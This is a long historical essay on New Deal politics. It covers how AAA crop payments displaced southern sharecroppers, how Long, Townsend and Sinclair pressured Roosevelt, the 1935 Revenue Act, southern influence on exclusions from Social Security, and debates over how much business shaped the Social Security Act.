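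About half the state legislatures then passed laws restricting foreclosures. Minnesota's law let courts give a borrower up to two more years to save the farm, as long as he paid a reasonable rent in the meantime. In January 1934, the Supreme Court upheld that law by five votes to four, ruling that the emergency justified it. *The New Deal and the Diffusion of Tractors in the 1930s* (Fishback, Kantor and Sorensen, 2005) cites an estimate that state foreclosure moratoria, New Deal farm loans and crop payments together saved between 28,000 and 120,000 farms. The range is wide, and it doesn't show how many of those farms the moratoria saved by themselves.

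Congress was debating the farm bill while this went on. In January 1933, Edward O'Neal, the head of the American Farm Bureau Federation, an organization of better-off farmers, had warned senators of revolution in the countryside within a year. In late April, a crowd in Le Mars, Iowa, dragged a judge from his courtroom and put a rope around his neck because he wouldn't promise to stop signing foreclosures. Two weeks later the Agricultural Adjustment Act became law, and the Holiday Association called off a national strike planned for the next day.

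Protests by Reno's Holiday Association made the countryside look dangerous and probably led Congress to act sooner, but they didn't determine what it passed. The association's members wanted guaranteed prices. Congress instead adopted a plan from agricultural economists that paid farmers to grow less. The plan had the support of the Farm Bureau, which was well organized and had contacts in Washington.

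### Why paying landowners pushed tenants out

The Act relied on the fact that people buy nearly as much cotton when it is expensive as when it is cheap. *Labor for the Picking* (Whatley 1983) cites an estimated price elasticity of 0.12 for 1914 to 1929, which means that a 10 percent rise in price cut the quantity buyers wanted by only 1.2 percent. A smaller crop could therefore bring in more money than a larger one. To get farmers to plant less, the government paid them for each idle acre, at a national rate multiplied by the farm's usual yield. The share of cotton land under contract rose from 73 percent in 1933 to 94 percent in 1935.

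On southern plantations, the landlord signed the cotton contract with the government. A sharecropper owned neither land nor mules, and in most of the Deep South the law treated him as an employee with a claim on part of the crop. Under the contract for 1934 and 1935, the government paid about 4.5 cents a pound on the cotton that a cropper's idle land would have grown, of which the landlord kept 4 cents and the cropper got half a cent.

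A landlord could get the whole payment by dismissing the sharecropper and working the remaining land with day laborers. He also needed fewer workers because he was planting less. The contract asked landlords to keep their usual number of tenants as far as possible, but local committees of farmers enforced it, and Holley notes in *The Negro in the New Deal Resettlement Program* that tenants had no place on them. One Black sharecropper quoted in *The American Promise* received only $75 a year from the subsidies. She explained that the politicians, the judge and the sheriff were all landlords.

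Henry Wallace, the secretary of agriculture, knew that the acreage cuts were causing unemployment and compared the effect to that of closing factories in the cities. Early in 1935, lawyers in his department ruled that landlords had to keep the same tenants, not just the same number. Wallace let the head of the farm program fire the lawyers responsible and withdraw the ruling. Whatley points out that most Black southerners couldn't vote and that Roosevelt took care not to offend southern members of Congress.

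### How many tenants lost their place?

Myrdal's *An American Dilemma* (1944) reports, from the farm census, that the number of sharecroppers fell by almost a third between 1930 and 1940. Myrdal directly blamed the Agricultural Adjustment Act. But his figure covers every cause of the decline, including the loss of foreign markets for cotton, and he conceded that low prices would eventually have cut employment anyway. Many of those no longer counted as sharecroppers also stayed in farming as wage laborers.

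*An American Dilemma* dates most of the acreage cuts to before 1935 but most of the displacement of tenants to later years. This timing puzzled Myrdal, who explained it by officials' attempts to treat tenants more fairly. He cites a sample of about 3,000 plantation families whose average benefit rose from $11 in 1934 to $27 in 1937. Tenants had no right to stay, so the more of the payment a tenant was entitled to, the more his landlord could gain by getting rid of him.

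Later researchers tried to isolate the program's effect. Depew, Fishback and Rhode (2013), in *New deal or no deal in the Cotton South*, found that cotton counties with more program spending lost more sharecroppers, Black and white in similar numbers. Tenants who managed their own plots were also hurt, Black tenants more than white. For 23 plantation counties along the Mississippi, Whatley calculated how many tenants landlords would have displaced if all of them had sought the full payment, and his estimate was close to the actual decline. He thought that some landlords had kept their tenants, and that cheaper harvest labor had led others to dismiss more people than he calculated.

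The economist Lee Alston doubts that landlords needed to evict anyone. With so few jobs elsewhere, a landlord could tell a tenant to sign over the government check or accept a smaller share of the crop. Fishback and colleagues report a study by Alston and Joseph Ferrie of plantations in Jefferson County, Arkansas, a county that received more program money per person than the state average. Between 1930 and 1937, wage workers there moved up to sharecropping, most sharecroppers remained sharecroppers, and tenants moved down to sharecropping. This is hard to reconcile with mass eviction, but it comes from only one county. The comparison across the cotton counties is better evidence, and Alston accepts that the program hurt tenants by reducing the demand for labor.

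### The tractor and the cotton picker

In the 1920s, well-informed people expected southern landlords to keep their sharecroppers until someone built a machine that could pick cotton. A tractor replaced men and mules at plowing time, but a planter still needed many pickers in the autumn, and he secured them by giving families a plot for the year. Buying a tractor saved him little because he had to keep the sharecroppers anyway.

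The Depression and the Act removed this constraint before a practical picking machine existed. Planters could now hire unemployed people, many of them former tenants, to pick by the day. Southern relief offices commonly shut down work projects at harvest time so that people would have to take the planters' wages. In effect, the government helped support the planters' workforce for the rest of the year. Whatley argues that landlords could then displace their tenants and switch to tractors and hired labor years before the mechanical picker came into wide use after the Second World War.

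Government money also helped farmers buy the machines. The share of American farms with a tractor rose from 16.8 percent in 1930 to 32.4 percent in 1940, despite the Depression. Fishback and colleagues compared counties and tried to account for the possibility that the money went to places already mechanizing. They found that crop payments, farm loans, and relief and public works spending all encouraged farmers to buy tractors, although the estimate for crop payments is the least precise. Payments gave farmers cash, federal loans were cheaper than private ones, and price supports made it less risky to take on debt. Public jobs probably made hired hands harder to find. Tractors were also improving quickly in these years, so farmers would have bought more of them even without the New Deal.

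### What the tenants' union gained

In July 1934, eleven white and seven Black men founded the Southern Tenant Farmers' Union near Tyronza, Arkansas, after a local planter had evicted some of his tenants. The union sued him under the cotton contract and lost. Planters and sheriffs beat, jailed and evicted members. The union's best result came from a cotton pickers' strike in the autumn of 1935, when many planters raised the rate to about 75 cents per hundred pounds. Pickers had some power during the few weeks of harvest because cotton spoils if left in the field. A strike the next spring, when planters needed less labor, ended in violence and defeat.

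The union also drew national attention to the evictions. Roosevelt appointed a committee on farm tenancy in 1936, and the following year Congress passed a law to lend tenants money to buy land. Fewer than 2,000 of the country's nearly three million tenants got a loan in the first year. Supporters also set up the Delta Cooperative Farm in Mississippi in 1936, where former sharecroppers would own the farm in common and benefit from its machinery. Yelnosky (2023) reports that it closed after six years.

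### Why the landowners kept more

Landowning farmers could hurt the lenders they opposed by preventing a real foreclosure auction. Without one, a lender had no way to collect, and judges and sheriffs who needed their neighbors' votes were reluctant to force one. The unemployed could make a city harder to govern, but the mayor often had no money to give them. They got federal help when mayors joined them in asking for it.

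Farmers also had more support in Congress. Farm families were a quarter of the population in 1930, according to the Cato Institute, and thinly populated farm states had as many senators as New York. Crop payments favored areas whose representatives sat on the House Agriculture Committee. In the county study, Fishback and colleagues found that average farm size predicted these payments more strongly than income did. The unemployed had no equivalent committee, and their movement kept losing members who found work. The old people who backed the Townsend plan for federal pensions were better placed because old age, unlike unemployment, is permanent.

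These differences affected how long the gains lasted. Roosevelt closed the CWA after less than five months, despite protests, because he feared its cost and didn't want people to depend on it. In 1935 the federal government returned responsibility for people who couldn't work to the states and localities. The WPA ended in 1943, when the war had given nearly everyone a job. After the Supreme Court struck down the farm program's tax in January 1936, Congress replaced the program within eight weeks. Tenants had no such protection. In 1943, with the Farm Bureau's encouragement, Congress slashed the budget of the agency that lent to them, and by the 1960s millions of people had left the southern countryside.

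## How much did elections and rival politicians matter?

Protesters could frighten officials, but only Congress could pass a law, and voters replaced much of Congress between 1930 and 1936. Roosevelt also had rivals who promised more than he did and might have taken some of those voters from him. Both the elections and the rivals affected the laws of 1935. But about a hundred House Democrats came from the South, and southern Democrats set conditions for their votes.

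### Three elections

After the 1930 elections, the two parties held almost the same number of seats in each house. In 1932 the Democrats gained 97 seats in the House and 12 in the Senate, and they continued to gain seats after that.

| Election | House Democrats (of 435) | From outside the South | Senate Democrats (of 96) | From outside the South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 313 | 213 | 59 | 37 |
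| 1934 | 322 | 222 | 69 | 47 |
| 1936 | 334 | 234 | 76 | 54 |

The South here means the eleven states of the former Confederacy. A majority took 218 votes in the House and 49 in the Senate.

The 1932 victory gave Roosevelt the votes for emergency relief and the farm program. A president's party usually loses seats at the midterm, but in 1934 the Democrats gained in both houses. Roosevelt signed the Wagner Act, the Social Security Act and the Revenue Act within eight weeks in the summer of 1935. In 1936 he carried 46 of the 48 states, although business money went heavily to his opponent. The size of the Democratic majority can't be the whole explanation for the reforms, because the Congress elected in 1936 had the largest majority of the three but passed fewer major reforms than the one before it.

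It's unclear what these voters wanted. Roosevelt had promised in 1932 to balance the budget, and many people may have just been voting against the Depression. Caughey and colleagues (2020) found that Republicans who switched to the Democrats in presidential elections supported New Deal policies much more than Republicans who stayed. The Democrats also gained more in states where public support for the New Deal was higher and where incomes grew faster. People sometimes adopt the views of a politician they already like, so some switchers may have backed Roosevelt before they backed his policies. But a state's support for the policies predicted its presidential votes decades later even better than it predicted its votes at the time, which suggests that the policies themselves mattered.

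### Long, Townsend and Sinclair

Huey Long, a Democratic senator from Louisiana, backed Roosevelt in 1932 and soon turned against him. His Share Our Wealth program would have capped personal fortunes at a few million dollars and used the excess to give every family about $5,000 to set up a household, plus a yearly income of at least $2,000. By 1935 his office claimed more than seven million members, though joining cost nothing.

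Huey Long's plan to redistribute wealth would not have raised enough money. The IRS's *Statistics of Income* for 1935 lists only 41 tax returns with incomes of $1 million or more, totaling $73.6 million, or about 58 cents for each American. Long meant to take wealth as well as income, but much of that wealth was in factories and railroads, which are hard to turn into household goods. He was still a political threat, because a secret poll for the Democratic National Committee in 1935 suggested that he could win three to four million votes as a third-party candidate. Roosevelt had won by seven million in 1932, so Long could hardly have beaten him, but he might have tipped some close states to the Republicans.

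Francis Townsend, a doctor in Long Beach, California, wanted the government to use a 2 percent tax on all transactions to pay $200 a month to everyone over 60 who stopped working and spent the money within thirty days. With about ten million people over 60, the full cost would have been roughly a third of national output. His supporters formed 8,000 clubs with two million members at their peak, about a tenth of the country's old people, according to the UCI School of Social Sciences' *The Townsend Plan* (2024). An essay on the History News Network calls this a larger movement than the unemployed protests and union organizing combined. That seems inconsistent with the seven million union members of 1937, but no other movement had so many members who were sure to vote.

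Upton Sinclair, a novelist and longtime socialist, won the Democratic nomination for governor of California in 1934. Under his End Poverty in California (EPIC) plan, the state would have taken over idle farms and factories and let unemployed people run them as cooperatives. In November he lost to the Republican governor, Frank Merriam, by 879,537 votes to 1,138,620. The historian James Gregory points out that two years earlier the Socialist candidate for president had won barely more votes nationwide than Sinclair won in California.

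Business paid for much of the campaign against Sinclair. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Traumatic Birth of the Modern and Vicious Political Campaign* describes the work of Clem Whitaker and Leone Baxter, two political consultants whose clients included Pacific Gas and Electric and Standard Oil. Cinemas showed attacks on Sinclair in their newsreels, where audiences expected news. This clear use of instrumental power probably helped defeat him, but Roosevelt also declined to endorse him, and a third candidate took 13 percent of the vote.

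Business won a limited victory. Merriam had endorsed the Townsend plan during the campaign, and in 1935, with the state short of money, he signed California's first personal income tax. Meanwhile, the EPIC clubs had taken control of the state's Democratic Party, according to a University of Washington history of the campaign.

### The tax message of June 1935

Roosevelt's clearest answer to Long was a tax bill. On June 19, 1935, in his *Message to Congress on Tax Revision*, he asked for a tax on large inheritances in addition to the existing estate tax, higher rates on very large incomes, and a corporate tax that rose with a company's profits. He complained that income tax rates stopped rising at $1 million, so a man with $5 million a year paid the same rate as a man with $1 million. He wrote that "social unrest and a deepening sense of unfairness" were dangers to the country.

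Long responded to Roosevelt's tax proposal by telling the Senate he just wanted to say "Amen". Time's *Taxation*, published that week, listed the motives that people in Washington were suggesting, from spite against rich Republicans to undercutting Long until after the 1936 election. It also noted that the tax would hit a few hundred voters and please countless thousands. Republicans on the House tax committee also accused Roosevelt of political motives, and added that he had advised against raising taxes six months earlier.

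There is good evidence that raising money wasn't the main aim of Roosevelt's tax proposals. Romer and Romer (2012) note in *A Narrative Analysis of Interwar Tax Changes* that he never gave revenue as a reason for them. His Treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, told Congress that they might bring in anything from $118 million to $901.5 million. According to Thorndike (2009), in *The Fiscal Revolution and Taxation*, the Treasury's experts had studied tax reform the year before and recommended extending the income tax to part of the middle class, but Roosevelt did not propose this. Thorndike thinks Roosevelt had moral as well as political reasons. The two are hard to separate, because even if he believed that great fortunes were unjust, he also had a political reason to say so while Long was drawing large crowds.

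Congress weakened Roosevelt's 1935 tax plan in some places. It dropped the inheritance tax and instead raised the top estate tax rate from 60 to 70 percent. Roosevelt had suggested corporate rates from 10.75 to 16.75 percent, and Congress settled on 12.5 to 15. The Senate Finance Committee's *Revenue Bill of 1935* would have raised income tax rates only above $1 million, but the final act followed the House and raised them above $50,000. The top rate rose from 63 to 79 percent, on income above $5 million.

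The committee's report also gives the tax that a married man without dependents would owe at sample incomes. Comparing these amounts with the IRS figures shows how few people the new income tax rates affected.

| Yearly income | Tax under the old rates | Tax under the new rates | Returns at or above this income, 1935 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $8,900 | $8,900 | 10,680 |
| $100,000 | $30,600 | $32,500 | 2,647 |
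| $1 million | $571,000 | $679,000 | 41 |
| $5 million | $3.09 million | $3.79 million | one at most |

Americans filed 4.6 million returns that year, and the increase applied to about one in 430 of them. Most families didn't owe income tax. The Saturday Evening Post (2011) repeats a well-known claim that only John D. Rockefeller was rich enough for the top bracket. The IRS doesn't name anyone, but only one return for 1935 showed more than $4 million, so the claim is plausible.

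The House tax committee expected its version of the bill to raise $270 million in a full year, with only $45 million coming from the higher income tax rates. Most of the rest would come from taxes on inheritances, gifts and corporate profits. The government was then planning to spend about $4 billion a year on relief and recovery. The payroll taxes in the Social Security Act, which Roosevelt signed sixteen days before the Revenue Act, raised about $755 million in their first full year.

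As a way of sharing wealth, then, the act was largely symbolic, though it did affect the people at the very top. Income tax took 56 percent of incomes above $1 million in 1935 and 72 percent in 1937, when there were 49 such incomes, according to the IRS's *Statistics of Income for 1937*. Part of the increase came from a 1936 change in the taxation of dividends. Roosevelt had also asked for a constitutional amendment to allow taxes on the interest from state and local bonds, which were the easiest way for the very rich to avoid income tax, but the amendment had no real chance of passing.

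The act also hurt Roosevelt politically. Thorndike believes that no issue did more than taxation to turn wealthy Americans and business leaders against him. Nobody can know whether the act would have kept Long's supporters behind Roosevelt had Long lived. A gunman shot Long in September 1935, and he died eleven days after Roosevelt signed the act. The third party that some of his followers backed in 1936 won about 2 percent of the vote.

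### Did Townsend change the Social Security Act?

Townsend's movement came too late to give Roosevelt the idea of social insurance. Roosevelt was already promising protection against "the vicissitudes of modern life" in June 1934, and the Townsend clubs spread mostly after that summer. His labor secretary, Frances Perkins, credited the Depression, saying that nothing less shocking would have "bumped the American people into a social security system" (quoted in Roosevelt House's *Social Security at 90*).

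The old-age insurance in the Act was also nearly the opposite of what Townsend wanted. Workers earned their pensions by paying a tax on their wages, and the first monthly checks weren't due until 1942. Old-age assistance was the part that resembled his plan, because it helped the states support old people in need right away. The federal government paid half of the first $30 a month that each person received, whereas Townsend had proposed $200 a month.

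Still, the movement probably helped the bill through Congress. Perkins herself recalled Roosevelt saying that Congress couldn't stand the pressure of the Townsend plan without a real pension program to offer instead. The Social Security Administration's *The Townsend Plan Movement* also finds some evidence that Townsend's growing influence prodded Roosevelt to act. A congressman who disliked federal pensions but had hundreds of club members in his district could prefer Roosevelt's bill for strategic reasons, since it let him vote against Townsend's $200 a month and still vote for a pension. The House rejected a version of the Townsend plan by a wide margin in April 1935 and then passed the administration's bill.

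The sociologist Edwin Amenta goes further in *When Movements Matter* (2006), arguing that the pension movement supplied much of the political force behind old-age policy in its early years, even though it never won its main demand. The case is stronger for the years after 1935. Congress took the movement seriously enough to open a hostile investigation in 1936, and by the late 1930s more than 100 members had joined a Townsend caucus. In 1939 Congress moved the first monthly pensions up to 1940, added benefits for wives and widows, and canceled a scheduled rise in the payroll tax. Townsend's supporters weren't the only people asking for these changes. Employers wanted lower taxes too, and many economists worried that the system was taking money out of the economy before it paid any back.

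### Did spending win votes?

The county records showed that relief spending depended on votes as well as hardship. Politicians have a reason to spend that way only if voters reward them for it.

It is hard to tell whether relief spending won votes for Roosevelt. If counties with more relief spending voted more heavily for him, the money may have won the votes, but officials may also have sent it where his support was already growing, or hardship may have increased both. *Did the New Deal Solidify the 1932 Democratic Realignment?* (Kantor, Fishback and Wallis, 2012) addresses this problem with instrumental variables. Researchers using this method look for something that affected how much money a county got but had no separate influence on how it voted, and then use only the differences in spending that this factor explains.

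The estimated 10-point gain from average spending, compared with none, equals one point for every $28 per person if the effect was proportional. Roosevelt won 61 percent of the vote in 1936, so an effect that large would account for most of his lead over an even split. But few counties received almost no money, so the full 10 points is partly an extrapolation. The method also fails if whatever determined where the money went influenced votes in some other way.

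Kantor and colleagues also found that the lasting shift toward the Democrats depended on how many voters Roosevelt won over in 1936 and 1940, after they had seen what he did, and not on the 1932 landslide. This fits evidence that local hardship had only a moderate effect on a typical county's vote, and that the effect had faded somewhat by 1940. A government that came to office because of a collapse could therefore keep its voters by spending on them, and Roosevelt's rivals had less to offer once voters were receiving checks.

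### The price of southern votes

Roosevelt couldn't rely on northern and western Democrats alone. Even after the 1934 election they had only 47 senators, two short of a majority. A few progressive Republicans could make up the difference on some bills, but southerners also ran the committees. Robert Doughton of North Carolina chaired the House committee that handled both Social Security and taxes, and Pat Harrison of Mississippi chaired its counterpart in the Senate.

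Most Black southerners couldn't vote, so southern members of Congress answered mainly to white voters, and landowners were the best organized among them. A landowner who paid pickers and cooks very little had reason to fear any federal law that gave those workers another income, a minimum wage or a union. The main labor and insurance laws left out farm workers and household servants. Roosevelt knew he needed southern lawmakers' support. When Walter White, head of the NAACP, the country's main civil rights organization, asked him to support a federal law against lynching, Roosevelt answered that southern committee chairmen would then block every other bill he needed.

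The 1936 election gave Roosevelt less freedom than it seemed to, even though the Democrats won a majority in both houses even without counting their southern members. In 1937, southern Democrats and Republicans on the House Rules Committee, which decides what the House may vote on, held up the minimum wage bill. Supporters had to collect 218 signatures to force it onto the floor. The law that passed in 1938 kept the usual exclusions.

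### Race or administrative difficulty?

Historians disagree about whether the same bargain explains the exclusions from Social Security. Charles Hamilton Houston, a lawyer who testified for the NAACP in 1935, compared the bill to a sieve with "holes just big enough for the majority of Negroes to fall through" (quoted in SAMHSA's *Charles H. Houston and the New Deal Exclusion*). Perea, in *The Echoes of Slavery*, takes a similar view of the New Deal as a whole and traces racist exclusions through the recovery act, the farm program, Social Security and the minimum wage law.

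The main reply comes from Larry DeWitt, a historian at the Social Security Administration, who argues in *The Decision to Exclude Agricultural and Domestic Workers from the 1935 Social Security Act* (2010) that the evidence doesn't support racial bias as the cause of the exclusion. The Act left out about half of all workers, and since Black people were about a tenth of the workforce, most of those it left out were white. It also excluded sailors and casual laborers, whom southern planters had no particular reason to worry about.

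The record of who proposed the exclusion also supports DeWitt's argument. Roosevelt's cabinet committee had recommended covering nearly everyone, but Morgenthau, a New Yorker, told Congress that the Treasury would find it extremely difficult to collect the tax from farm workers and servants. His objection was a surprise because he had signed the committee's report and, according to the blog BeyondTHC, had never complained about its coverage before. For unemployment insurance, *Left Out* offers another explanation that doesn't depend on the South. Other countries' programs commonly excluded the same workers, and the American experts who drafted the law worked closely with their counterparts abroad.

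Covering servants was difficult because a housewife with one maid kept no payroll, but it could be done. Edwin Witte, who directed the cabinet committee's staff, told the House that it would probably require a stamp system, in which an employer buys stamps and sticks them in the worker's book. Britain already used such a system. The Social Security Administration reprints his testimony in *Statements Giving Reasons Why Certain Groups Were Excluded From Social Security Act*.

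Administrative difficulty also doesn't explain the other laws very well. The Wagner Act collected no tax, yet it left out the same two groups. Southern members of Congress did intervene openly in another part of the Social Security bill. The original draft required states to pay old people enough for "decency and health", but Senator Harry Byrd of Virginia and others got that requirement removed, partly because they didn't want federal officials telling southern states what to pay elderly Black people.

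DeWitt is probably right that Treasury officials proposed excluding farm workers and servants for administrative reasons, and southern members were probably glad to accept. But that doesn't explain why Congress left them out when it could have paid for a stamp system. The makeup of its committees surely mattered in that choice. These workers had few votes and almost no unions, so nobody in Congress had much to lose by agreeing with Morgenthau. Congress didn't repeal the exclusions until the 1950s, and in the meantime these workers earned no federal pension from their jobs.

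## Were business leaders ever persuaded?

While southern Democrats were setting their terms for the Social Security Act, a handful of executives from very large companies advised the officials drafting it. Experts paid by John D. Rockefeller Jr. did some of the drafting. Yet both business federations eventually attacked the bill. Since the 1980s, scholars have argued about whether the executives who helped wanted the law or only expected it to pass. A few probably wanted federal pensions by the end of 1934, largely because company pensions were in trouble. Most of the others were making the best of a law they expected anyway, and almost none of them wanted the Wagner Act.

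### The executives who worked with Roosevelt

In 1931 Gerard Swope, president of General Electric, published a plan for trade associations to regulate their own industries and run pensions and unemployment insurance for their workers. The government would do little more than supervise. Hacker and Pierson quote his warning to a Senate committee that once the government begins to help, "there is no economic restraint. You can vote money."

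Swope had changed his mind by March 1934. In *How Corporate Moderates Created the Social Security Act*, Domhoff describes a White House meeting where Swope told Roosevelt that the government could insure everyone from birth. Parents would pay small premiums for a child's life insurance, and from the age of 20 workers and their employers would both contribute. Swope suggested that employers pay two-thirds of the cost, while Roosevelt preferred an even split. Roosevelt's other advisers later found the plan too ambitious. The story comes from Swope's interviews with his biographer, so it may flatter him. But if Swope had only wanted to limit the damage, he would hardly have offered to have employers pay more than the president asked.

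Swope also chaired the Business Advisory Council, a group of 41 executives that the secretary of commerce set up in 1933. Walter Teagle, the president of Standard Oil of New Jersey, ran the council's labor committee and filled it with members of the Special Conference Committee. That group consisted of labor relations managers from about a dozen companies, including General Motors and U.S. Steel, and had been meeting quietly since 1919. The labor committee's first report praised company unions and criticized independent ones.

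Marion Folsom, the treasurer of Eastman Kodak, had been experimenting with company unemployment plans since the early 1920s. Henry Harriman, a Boston utility executive, led the Chamber of Commerce until the spring of 1935.

These men could draw on Industrial Relations Counselors, a consulting firm that Rockefeller incorporated in 1926 and mostly paid for himself. He wanted it to keep unions out by giving workers other ways to raise grievances, but it also advised companies on pensions and unemployment benefits. In 1931 a business research group, using the firm's work, still hoped that good company pensions would remove any excuse for "the dubious expedient of state pensions".

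The Depression made that hope look unrealistic. By 1932 more workers were reaching retirement age, retired workers were living longer, and low interest rates were cutting the income of pension funds. Late in 1933 the government brought in three experts to design pensions for railroad workers. Murray Latimer and Bryce Stewart came from Rockefeller's firm, and J. Douglas Brown ran a research unit at Princeton that Rockefeller money supported. They used a federal relief grant to hire laid-off clerks, who collected the records of 400,000 employees.

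According to Domhoff, this work taught the three men that a public system could cost large companies far less than their own pensions. He also says railroad employers were pleased with the outcome. That claim is hard to reconcile with the railroads' lawsuit against the 1934 pension law, which the Supreme Court struck down in May 1935.

### Who designed old-age insurance?

In June 1934 Roosevelt asked a cabinet committee to plan a social insurance bill, and Edwin Witte, a Wisconsin economist, became its staff director. Brown helped write the pension plan with Barbara Armstrong, a Berkeley law professor whom even Domhoff considers independent. Latimer led the officials who reviewed the plan. Witte wanted Stewart to study unemployment insurance. Stewart refused to leave New York or his job, so the government put almost the entire research staff of Rockefeller's firm on its payroll.

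Domhoff argues that the pension plan followed principles that large companies and insurers had already worked out. Benefits depended on past wages, and employers and workers both paid in. The executives also wanted a separate tax instead of general revenue, because it would help keep benefits small. Roosevelt was stricter about this than the experts, whose plan would have needed general revenue from 1965. He insisted on higher payroll taxes instead, but the executives disliked the large reserve fund that these taxes would build up.

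Swope, Teagle, Folsom, the instrument maker Morris Leeds and Sam Lewisohn of Miami Copper sat on a council of outside advisers. These five executives may have helped save old-age insurance. In November 1934 Roosevelt said publicly that he didn't know whether it was time for a federal law on old-age security. Brown later recalled that the executives' support in December "carried great weight with those in authority".

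Hacker and Pierson prefer the account of Witte's biographer, who thinks graphs convinced the cabinet committee by showing insured pensions gradually replacing old-age assistance, which the government would otherwise have to keep paying for. Both accounts could be true, but Brown may have given the executives too much credit, since he had helped write the plan and worked with these companies for years.

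Hacker and Pierson also find it hard to name a single significant provision that Industrial Relations Counselors suggested. Their doubt is fair for unemployment insurance, because two Wisconsin economists had devised its tax credit for employers in 1933, but it seems too strong for pensions, given what Latimer did. Domhoff makes the opposite mistake when he treats experts as representatives of whoever paid them. Stewart had once run an employment exchange for a clothing workers' union, and his later work for Rockefeller doesn't prove that he shared the views of oil executives.

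### Four accounts of what business wanted

The sociologist Jill Quadagno, in *Welfare Capitalism and the Social Security Act of 1935* (1984), sees the government as a broker between large corporations, smaller firms and southern planters. She argues that it met workers' demands on terms business could accept. Domhoff gives the corporate moderates a bigger role. He thinks they and their experts created the Act's main principles, and that southern Democrats then added the exceptions planters wanted.

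The political scientist Peter Swenson starts from competition between employers. *Interrogations #6 with EOW comments* (2002), a set of University of Wisconsin seminar notes on his book *Capitalists Against Markets*, describes this competition in coal mining and clothing. Starting a business in either industry took little money, so new firms could undercut established ones by paying lower wages. The established firms wanted a wage floor but had trouble enforcing one on each other, so some accepted unions, which could enforce it for them.

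Compulsory social insurance could help in a similar way. Suppose two companies each have a payroll of $1 million, and one spends $30,000 a year on pensions and unemployment benefits while the other spends nothing. At the 1938 rates, Social Security taxes would cost each company about $40,000. If the first company could then drop its own benefits, its costs would rise by about $10,000 and its rival's by about $40,000, so the first company would no longer be at a disadvantage.

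Swenson accepts that groups other than employers pressured Congress to act. In his view, reformers listened to executives and designed a law that many firms would support once they had lived with it. He thinks many more executives favored the bill than the few who backed it openly. He contrasts the law with the Wagner Act, which contained provisions that employers hated and kept fighting.

The historian Colin Gordon goes further and calls the New Deal "a creature of business demands" (quoted in Paster 2015, *Bringing Power Back In*). He argues that firms had tried for years to limit competition through private agreements, which broke down whenever someone cheated, so they turned to the federal government to enforce order. His argument explains the recovery act of 1933, with its industry codes, better than it explains the laws of 1935. Hacker and Pierson point out that Gordon mentions the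 1932 election only twice, in passing, although it removed the party closest to business from power.

Political scientist Thomas Ferguson's *From Normalcy to New Deal* (1984) argues that firms could afford to tolerate labor reform if wages were a small share of their costs. An oil refinery, for example, needs few workers for the amount it produces. If wages are 10 percent of its costs, a 20 percent raise adds 2 percent to the total. The same raise adds 10 percent at a textile mill where wages are half of all costs. Some of the firms with low wage shares also sold abroad and liked Roosevelt's policy of lowering tariffs. Ferguson counts Standard Oil of New Jersey and General Electric among them.

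Ferguson's theory may help explain why these two companies accepted social insurance, but it doesn't fit their record on unions. Both belonged to the Special Conference Committee, and Domhoff reports that all but one or two of its members joined the campaign against the Wagner Act. Several members were also stockpiling dynamite and other weapons. Unions could take away much of managers' authority even when they cost a company little in wages.

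### What Lund and Folsom said about their colleagues

In 1985 Theda Skocpol and the sociologist Edwin Amenta answered Quadagno in *Did Capitalists Shape Social Security?* They objected that only a few business representatives had cooperated, while the national federations had opposed the law. Hacker and Pierson later added evidence that many of these representatives had cooperated for strategic reasons.

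Their best evidence is a private talk to other employers in October 1934 by Robert Lund, the chairman of the National Association of Manufacturers. Lund said that members of the Business Advisory Council almost unanimously thought unemployment insurance wouldn't work but had decided not to oppose it. "Their disposition is to support something which they themselves don't believe in," he told his audience, and asked them not to repeat it. He also admitted that employers weren't in a position to go to the White House and make demands.

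Lund wanted business to fight, so he may have assumed too readily that his colleagues secretly agreed with him. Swope, for one, had already asked Roosevelt for more insurance than the government would provide. But Lund knew these men, and he wasn't trying to impress the public.

Folsom also remembered little support among employers. In an interview many years later, he estimated that "only about five per cent of employers" had favored anything like Social Security, and he thought Roosevelt had been lucky to find five executives for the advisory council. Folsom was guessing, but he had no obvious reason to understate support for his own side. Four of the five executives came from companies that already had unemployment plans, which very few firms had. They were therefore a poor sample of business opinion, but they were also the kind of employers Swenson would expect to favor the law.

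Folsom and Harriman both thought some legislation was inevitable, so their help with the bill is weak evidence that they wanted it. Witte wrote that Harriman wanted business to stop trying to block legislation and work on getting it into an acceptable form. The consulting firm had similarly advised its clients in July 1934 "to prepare for the advent of various forms of social insurance".

Public statements are also hard to interpret, because opposing a popular bill was risky. Swenson relies partly on a survey of 24 industries that a publishers' representative, L. C. Morrow, presented to the Senate. Morrow testified that industry supported the aims of social security but asked for "very slow action", especially on pensions and unemployment insurance, because a payroll tax might hold back the recovery. Witte thought that businessmen who praised the principle and attacked the details were usually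 trying to kill most of the bill.

### Three proposals that failed

If the executives had been in charge, they should have won on the points they cared about, but Hacker and Pierson describe three failed attempts by employers to change the bill.

Under the "subsidy" plan for unemployment insurance, the federal government would have collected the tax and returned the money to states that met its standards. Large companies wanted common standards so that firms in low-wage states couldn't undercut them. The advisory council backed the plan by nine votes to seven, with all five executives in favor. The cabinet committee wavered, at one point agreeing on a federal system and then reversing itself within a day or so after hearing from members of Congress.

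The executives also wanted workers to pay part of the unemployment tax. Union leaders and many social workers replied that industry caused unemployment and should pay for it. All five executives voted for workers' contributions, which Roosevelt had originally favored too, but the cabinet committee left them out.

The third proposal was the Clark amendment, named after Senator Bennett Champ Clark of Missouri. It would have exempted companies with their own pension plans from federal old-age insurance. Companies with young workforces could have insured them cheaply outside the federal system, leaving the government with the workers who cost the most to insure. The amendment's supporters produced a list of more than 100 employers who reportedly wanted it, including Gulf Oil and Standard Oil of Ohio. The Senate adopted it in June 1935 by 51 votes to 35. Roosevelt said he wouldn't sign a bill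 that contained it, and the Senate gave it up after a two-month standoff.

Domhoff agrees that the executives lost on unemployment insurance, but he thinks they lost to southern planters. Latimer, who had grown up in Mississippi, wrote early in 1935 that almost all southern members of Congress distrusted federal plans of this kind because they feared Washington would dictate what their states paid Black people. If Domhoff is right, one wealthy group defeated another. That weakens the case that reformers overpowered business, but it also means that the corporate moderates didn't control the outcome. They did save the option of separate company funds, which would favor firms that rarely laid anyone off. Folsom assured Kodak's president that either version would let states allow such funds.

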